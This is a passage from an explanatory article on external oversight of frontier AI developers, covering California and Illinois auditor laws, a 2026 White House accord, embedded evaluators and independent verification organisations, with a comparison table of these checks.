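California has focused on auditors. AB 1405 requires them to register with the state by 2029. A companion law, SB 813, lets an organisation earn an official designation by showing that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated organisation, and registration under AB 1405 doesn't by itself give auditors access to a company's files.

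On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls can test whether a review happened, as financial auditors have learned to do, or only check that someone signed. Because the accord is not legally enforceable, each company can decide how much its auditor may examine.

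Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further by pledging to embed independent evaluators in their companies. These evaluators are to have "employee-like" privileges and see models before release. Someone with an employee's access could read the draft risk report, notice which tests are missing and ask the biologist what worried her. They would learn more about the reasons for a release than they could from an annual visit, and early enough to affect the decision.

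But the company invites the evaluators and sets their terms. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun, and that limits on time and information cast doubt on the quality of the work. When METR reviewed Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's own policy sometimes requires an external review that covers the reasoning in its risk report, but the review comes only after two executives have approved the report.

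| Outside check | Is it binding? | Can the auditor examine the reasons for an approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Possibly, because the audit concerns risk assessments |
| California, AB 1405 | On auditors, who must register by 2029 | Registration alone gives no access |
| California, SB 813 | Developers need not take part | Only if a developer agrees |
| White House accord | No | As far as each company allows |
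| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Probably, though the company can limit access and publication |

### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Connecticut has begun a pilot with up to five of them, and Virginia is studying the idea. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill proposed in Congress, licensed organisations would assess large developers every six months to verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks. These assessments would test whether the safeguards work, which matters more to the public than whether a committee followed its procedure. But a committee can approve a safe model for a bad reason, so a favourable assessment would not prove compliance with a rule against approving on evaluations alone.

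Kalkar and her co-authors, who work for AI-evaluation organisations and so have some interest in the field's growth, think current proposals focus too much on frontier models. They want verification to cover a particular service or decision process in the setting where people use it. The same model might need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They would also define what each finding covers, including the system version, who has authority to decide, and the oversight arrangements.

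This approach could suit a release committee. A verifier could review how the committee uses AI evaluations and check whether its members had other evidence for each severe risk. The finding would apply only to that decision process and that version of the AI judge, so the developer would need a new check if it replaced the judge or let a model start selecting transcripts.

Kalkar and her co-authors would also require verifiers to document the basis for every finding, favourable or not, and to list what they did not examine. If a developer showed the verifier its minutes and signatures but withheld the evidence behind the vote, the verifier would have to disclose this in the public report, so that readers could see that a favourable finding covered only the procedure.
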